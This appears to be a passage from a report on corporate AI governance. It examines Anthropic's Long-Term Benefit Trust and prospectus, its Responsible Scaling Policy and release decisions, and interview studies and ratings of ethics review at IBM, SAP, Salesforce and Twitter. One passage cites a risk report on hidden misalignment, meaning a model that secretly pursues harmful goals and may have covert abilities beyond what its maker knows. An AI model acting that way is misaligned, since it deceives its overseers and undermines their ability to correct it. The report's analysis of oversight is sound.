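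None of the four trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety. Paul Christiano, who now serves on OpenAI's committee, was one of the first trustees but left in 2024. After reading the company's share prospectus, Mowshowitz described the trust in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

### What the founders kept

Anthropic filed the prospectus in October 2026, before selling shares to the public for the first time. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of share:

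| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors, which is four of seven |
| F | A company formed by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which also decides the other three directors |
| E | Employees, except the co-founders | Certain limited matters only |
| A | Public investors and others | One general vote per share |
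| N | Strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires |

The founders can therefore win any general vote they agree on, however many shares the public buys. If most of them cannot agree, their votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

The founders also influence who joins the board. Because the trust elects most directors, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and does not require an independent nominating committee. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, reported that Anthropic used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee. She is a co-founder and the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

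Before the filing, it was unclear how easily shareholders could get rid of the trust. Anthropic had said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would grow over time, but it had not published the figures. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post from the website AI Lab Watch, argued that nobody had shown the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

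The terms in the prospectus protect the trust from outside investors, and Stokel-Walker notes that any change needs agreement from several groups. But the terms may not protect the trust from the people it oversees. Mowshowitz reads them as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule it.

Employees may protect the mission, as Google's did when they protested against Project Maven, but they may also side with a popular chief executive. OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. After employees revolted and investors applied pressure, he returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. An independent review later attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust rather than a safety dispute, but the episode still shows that a board with the clear legal power to fire a chief executive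 can be unable to make that decision last.

### Who decides on a release

Anthropic's own rules for managing catastrophic risks are called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of the policy between September 2023 and May 2026, when version 3.3 took effect.

Under the 2025 rules in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the decision worked like this:

1. Staff tested a new model and reported whether it had reached a dangerous level of capability, and whether its safeguards were adequate.
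2. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of putting the policy into practice, decided whether to go ahead.
3. They sent their decision and the supporting reports to the board of directors and the trust before the release. They did not need either body's approval.

The board approved changes to the policy itself, after consulting the trust.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, but the same two people probably still decide on releases, since its published summaries of the changes do not mention a new decision-maker. The first two Responsible Scaling Officers, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, are both co-founders, so this check is much less independent than an institutional review board. The directors can overrule the chief executive, but Frazier had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus that managers defer to the board on a release.

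Version 3.2, from April 2026, gave the trustees the right to regular briefings from Anthropic and to request an outside review of its Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. The trustees must approve the company's choice of reviewer.

The right to an outside review is valuable because the trustees would struggle to check these reports alone. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment, in which a model secretly pursues harmful goals in most situations, is "very unlikely", but acknowledges that the models might have stronger covert abilities than Anthropic believes. An economist or a health executive would need expert help to judge that argument.

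Suppose managers plan to release a model in three weeks and the trustees think its safeguards are weak. The trustees can raise their concern with the chief executive, who may disagree. They can request an outside review, which may take longer than three weeks. They can also urge the directors they appointed to step in, and four directors voting together could order the chief executive to wait. Directors must use their own judgement, so the trustees cannot tell them how to vote. If the directors refuse, the trustees can replace them, but the model may already be on sale by then.

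The trust has not always had four directors in place. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) worked out who had elected each board member. Jay Kreps resigned from one of the trust's seats in May 2026, and the trustees had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. In a tie, the company's rules at the time gave Dario Amodei the deciding vote. The trust's directors therefore lacked a majority for more than four months, although nobody could have stopped the trustees from filling the seat.

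Two of the directors the trust chose, Vas Narasimhan of the drug company Novartis and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, made up the board's safety and risk committee at the time of the filing. They can question managers more closely than the trustees can, and may be the trust's best way to influence a release.

Accounts of the trust's own powers differ. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, says the trust can block important company decisions. But Popular AI points out that under the prospectus the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. The trust gets advance notice of some actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to somebody else, but this notice isn't a veto over ordinary releases. It presumably gives the trustees time to object through their directors,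 as loops suggests.

### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's earlier policy relied on "if-then" commitments. For example, if a model could give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards. If it could not provide them, it had promised to stop.

Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy dropped Anthropic's promise to pause on its own. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* describes the main change as a split between what Anthropic will do by itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress, and it also publishes the Risk Reports.

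Anthropic gave two main reasons. First, its capability thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Two weeks before the rewrite, it had decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that the assessment was "more subjective than we would like". The second was competition. Kaplan told TIME that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training models while its rivals carried on.

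The competition argument has some merit, since a pause by one careful company could leave less careful ones in the lead. But Anthropic knew it had competitors when it made the original promise, and a promise to stop matters most when stopping would put the company at a disadvantage. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, read an early draft. He told TIME that the change was understandable but worried that danger could now increase gradually, without any single moment that would raise alarm.

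The rewrite also makes it harder for people inside the company to object. An employee or trustee could once point to a threshold and a promise to stop, but now has to argue that a risk is too high. Google's reviewers have had to do the same since the company deleted its list of forbidden technologies.

Anthropic had previously loosened a rule after failing to meet it. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It said the longer interval would prevent rushed, lower-quality tests. That is a sensible reason, but an outside regulator might have kept the deadline and asked the company to add staff.

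The rewritten policy still has some triggers. In November 2026, shortly before its shares began trading, Anthropic said it had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, condemned the company for racing to build AI that can improve itself.

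### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model far better at hacking than its predecessors, and decided not to offer it to the public. The company gave access to selected organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, so they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools.

No review body is known to have required the restriction. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card, a published safety assessment, that the restriction did not result from the Responsible Scaling Policy. The thresholds Anthropic was revising around that time concerned chemical and biological weapons and the automation of AI research, not hacking. Five days before the announcement, the company had clarified that it could still pause development when the policy did not require a pause.

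Anthropic has presented the restriction as a company decision and has not published a record of who proposed it, who disagreed or who had the final say. Kahn notes that the trustees advise managers on major decisions about AI's risks, so they may have been involved. But the trust's appointees did not become a majority of the board until a week later, when Narasimhan joined.

The restriction probably cost Anthropic some sales, but it also brought publicity and useful work with large customers. On 9 June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The public had waited about two months for such a model, and Anthropic had used that time to give defenders a head start.

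This was a responsible decision, but it isn't evidence that the trust constrained anyone. Managers restricted their own product because of a danger their written rules did not cover, and the policy would apparently have allowed a full release.

### Would the trust say no?

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the lawyers who designed it and published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, presents the trust as an attempt to adapt corporate governance to a powerful technology. An ordinary board can find it hard to refuse an offer that would enrich shareholders. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, the law professor Stavros Gadinis argued that Twitter's directors had to accept Elon Musk's very high offer even if they thought he would run the service badly. Anthropic's directors may weigh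 the public benefit, and trustees who would gain nothing from a sale appointed most of them.

The trust might also work without open conflict. A chief executive who expects four directors to object may drop a plan before the board discusses it, and trustees who privately persuade him have no reason to announce it.

The trust is not publicly known to have opposed Anthropic's managers or removed a director. DeepMind's health panel had much less formal power, but it published its criticisms every year. The trust does not have to publish anything about its work, so outsiders cannot tell whether the trustees have agreed with management, persuaded it or failed to challenge it.

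Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. According to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), investors will probably need to be patient for several years while the company spends billions. The new shareholders cannot vote the trustees out, but employees who own shares would also lose money if a delayed model lowered the share price. If Mowshowitz is right about the rules, the founders would need those employees' support to overrule the trust.

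## What studies across many companies show

Anthropic, OpenAI and the other companies described so far are among the most closely watched in the world, so their review bodies may not be typical. Researchers have also interviewed people who do this work at many other firms, usually promising not to name them or their employers. These interviews show how reviewers lose influence in everyday work, even without a scandal. Surveys and ratings cover far more companies but in much less detail.

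### The early interview studies

Three studies from before the rush to release chatbots describe much the same problems. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) drew on 17 interviews at well-known companies with more than 1,000 employees and a large presence in California. Most interviewees were responsible for ethics as part of their jobs.

Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019 for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020). Eleven interviewees did responsible-AI work as volunteers on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked alone.

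Ali, Christin and colleagues contacted more than 150 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) and interviewed 25, mostly current or former ethics staff. Many others declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from their employers' lawyers.

The samples are small and mostly American, and the researchers found many participants through other participants. Frustrated employees may also have been more willing to talk. The studies are therefore good evidence of how reviewers lose arguments, but much weaker evidence of how often this happens.

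### Why reviewers lose arguments

Companies reward employees for releasing products. One of Metcalf and colleagues' interviewees listed the usual measures of success as revenue, launches and clicks. Product managers control the time and money that a review needs, for example to replace faulty training data. Ethics staff told Ali and colleagues that product teams were mostly friendly and often agreed with them. But the teams had a launch date to meet, and no vice-president wanted to delay a colleague's product over an ethical concern.

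Reviewers often arrived after engineers had trained the model. A reviewer who objects to the training data at that stage is asking the team to redo months of work. Several interviewees also described a problem best solved by leaving AI out of the feature. A team can accept that advice fairly easily while sketching a product, but hardly ever in the week before release.

Most ethics staff could not order changes, so they relied on persuasion. One staff member avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. Another found out who had the most influence on a team before presenting any results. These tactics sometimes worked, but indifferent managers could avoid the careful review that sympathetic ones got. A director at a large company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult its fairness team, although academics had repeatedly criticised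 his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

Frequent reorganisation makes persuasion harder because a reviewer loses allies whenever managers change jobs. One intern had three bosses in three months. Many technology companies reorganise constantly, hoping to work faster, so managers can weaken ethics work without meaning to. The team moves at Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI may have had this effect whatever their purpose.

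The last difficulty is measurement. The same intern's company depended on keeping users engaged. To justify slowing the spread of harmful material, his team had to show that the company would lose more money by doing nothing. He never saw anyone manage it. Engineers who tried fairness tests asked whether they had to score 80% or 85%, and often no law or standard set a threshold.

Rakova and colleagues report that some staff used the fear of bad publicity instead, asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out. This can work well for a harm that would make a good news story, but much less well for one that outsiders would never notice.

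Reviewers without authority also take personal risks. One man left his company because he expected to be the one telling teams to cancel a launch, with no protection if they resented it. When Rakova and colleagues discussed their early results at a conference workshop, one resulting recommendation was to give people at several levels of a company the power to veto a project.

### Does the pattern still hold?

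Companies have since made this work more formal. Deng and colleagues, whose review covers research up to August 2025, describe steering committees, compulsory checklists and a few employers that count good documentation towards performance targets. They cite a researcher who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. By 2023, the practitioners thought people were taking AI ethics more seriously.

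More than 120 of the 161 studies in the review, including recent ones, report that companies give responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Staff describe burnout and a shortage of colleagues and time, and start-ups have even fewer resources than large firms. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, so outsiders' prejudice is unlikely to explain this finding. But the number of studies doesn't show how common the problem is among companies, and only nine of the studies included participants from Asia.

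*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) helps fill that gap with 17 interviews in China. The participants did or managed red teaming, which means attacking an AI system to find its faults, or closely related work. They too described resistance and inertia within organisations, and some risks to vulnerable users became visible only after release. Their average age was 26, and they included university researchers and outside contractors as well as company staff.

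The most useful recent study, *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2025), looks at the people ethics staff were trying to persuade. It draws on interviews with 25 product managers in the United States and a survey of 303 people in product-related jobs, who were recruited through an online research panel. About half the survey respondents were product managers, and the rest did related work such as marketing or design.

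One interviewee said that promotions were still "very tied to shipping stuff". In the survey, 77% said that they or their teams were unclear about what responsible use of generative AI meant. About 80% had taken at least one responsible step, most often protecting private data. Only 25% had audited an AI tool, and 14% had tested one by trying to make it misbehave. People can protect data by themselves with little effort, but an audit requires colleagues, training and time that a manager has to approve.

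The interviews also show a misunderstanding about who is in charge. Ethics staff had told Ali and colleagues that product managers held the power, but some product managers, especially at larger companies, assumed that other teams had already dealt with the ethical questions. One said he was "just trusting my colleagues have already approved this". If reviewers are waiting for the product manager to act, and the product manager thinks they have already approved the product, it can reach customers without anyone having decided the ethical questions. A written rule naming the person who must sign off would fix this with little effort.

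Smith and colleagues found that employees were more likely to take each responsible step in the survey if their leaders were committed to responsible AI. A company policy on generative AI had the strongest link with adversarial testing, where the odds were about 14 times as high with a policy. The probability rises by a smaller factor than the odds. If 5% of employees without a policy ran such tests, about 43% of those with one would. The survey cannot show that the policy caused the testing, because a cautious company may well introduce both.

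### How many companies have a committee?

Recent surveys count various kinds of AI committees, but few of these are clearly ethics boards. Sedgwick, a company that manages insurance claims, surveyed senior leaders at Fortune 500 companies. According to Fortune's *AI governance becomes a board mandate as operational reality lags*, 70% said their company had an AI risk committee, 41% said it had a dedicated AI governance team, and only 14% thought it was fully ready to deploy AI. The share of large companies with an ethics board is probably well below 70%, because a risk committee may deal mostly with lawsuits and security, and several respondents may have worked for the same company.

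*Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), a wider study by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors, using public disclosures and companies' survey answers (Digital Watch, *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*). Its figure is lower, with about 40% of companies reporting some involvement in AI at board or committee level (Portfolio Adviser, *Boards talking AI but not governing it*).

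Many of these committees may have little to review. Thomson Reuters reports that 72% of the companies conducted no AI impact assessments, and fewer than one in ten assessed effects on ethics or human rights. If the percentages describe the same companies, at least 12% of them had a board or committee involved in AI but no impact assessment for it to consider. Some companies may assess their systems without disclosing it, in which case the situation is better than these figures suggest.

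### Ratings of AI developers

The companies that build the most powerful models get mixed marks for governance. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, graded nine of them. The best grade for governance and accountability was a B, and four companies failed. Anthropic ranked first overall with 2.66 out of 4.3, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*.

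The institute campaigns on the dangers of AI, but it had seven outside reviewers assign the grades. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), they relied largely on public documents, research and news reports. The institute also sent the companies a questionnaire, which Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer. A failing grade may therefore mean that a company has poor oversight or that it publishes little about its oversight.

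Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers' written safety plans. One criterion was a clear oversight body outside the board of directors. Ten companies scored zero on it, and Anthropic scored 75% for its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Most of the plans left the chief executive wide discretion over whether to release a model.

Anthropic's trust received a high score even though it is not publicly known to have opposed the company's managers. Both ratings would be more useful if they also included the number of releases that reviewers had delayed or refused in the past year.

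### IBM, SAP and Salesforce

Some review bodies last for years with little publicity. IBM, SAP and Salesforce, which sell software mainly to other businesses, set up ethics bodies around 2018 that were still operating in 2025. Business customers often ask suppliers about legal and reputational risks, which gives these companies a commercial reason to keep reviewers. Deng and colleagues found that customer demand and regulation can both help staff win support for responsible-AI work.

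A network of employees in IBM's business units handles simpler cases and passes the harder ones up to the board. This partly solves the problem of late review, since someone close to the project can raise a concern early. The board's best-known decision is still its refusal to supply face recognition for detecting fevers, though IBM may have given up little by refusing.

SAP, a German company, has an internal committee of managers and an external panel of advisers. *SCOR* (2025), a paper proposing a framework for AI governance, uses SAP as an example of the two working together. The paper then describes a panel that can veto products, but at a hypothetical company. Neither of SAP's bodies is widely known to have stopped a product. They may have settled problems privately or had little influence.

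Salesforce created its Office of Ethical and Humane Use in 2018, after more than 650 employees asked it to reconsider its work for US Customs and Border Protection. The company kept that contract. In 2019, it barred customers from using its software to sell certain semi-automatic weapons to the public, the Washington Post reported. That restriction had nothing to do with AI, and the office's part in the decision is unclear.

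Metcalf and colleagues observed that companies rarely discuss products they chose not to launch, so their competitors learn mainly from public disasters. They called the result "blinkered isomorphism," in which companies copy one another's responses to famous scandals and overlook the same everyday harms.

### Twitter

Twitter had an unusually open AI ethics team. Rumman Chowdhury, one of the researchers behind the 2019 interviews at 19 organisations, joined in 2021 to lead it. That year the team published a study of the software that chose which part of a photograph to show in users' feeds. In comparisons between pairs of faces, the software favoured women over men by 8 percentage points and white people over Black people by 4.

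Twitter had already begun to show most photographs uncropped in its phone app after users complained of bias. Chowdhury concluded that people should decide how to crop their own pictures. The team therefore supported removing an AI feature, a step that ethics staff at other companies had struggled to achieve. It also published evidence that Twitter's algorithm amplified right-leaning politicians more than left-leaning ones in six of the seven countries the team studied.

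Elon Musk bought Twitter on 27 October 2022. About a week later the company laid off roughly half its staff, including nearly all of the ethics team.

Twitter had also founded a Trust and Safety Council in 2016, made up of about 100 civil rights groups and other outside organisations. The council advised on problems such as harassment, child exploitation and suicide, but had no power over the company's decisions. On 12 December Twitter dissolved it by email, shortly before members were due to meet company representatives, according to the Associated Press. Three members had resigned a few days earlier, saying that users' safety was getting worse.

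The ethics bodies at IBM and SAP both survived a change of chief executive. Twitter's team and council lasted less than seven weeks under a new owner who wanted to cut costs and had different views about moderation. They had no contract, separate funding or regulator that could have made him keep them.
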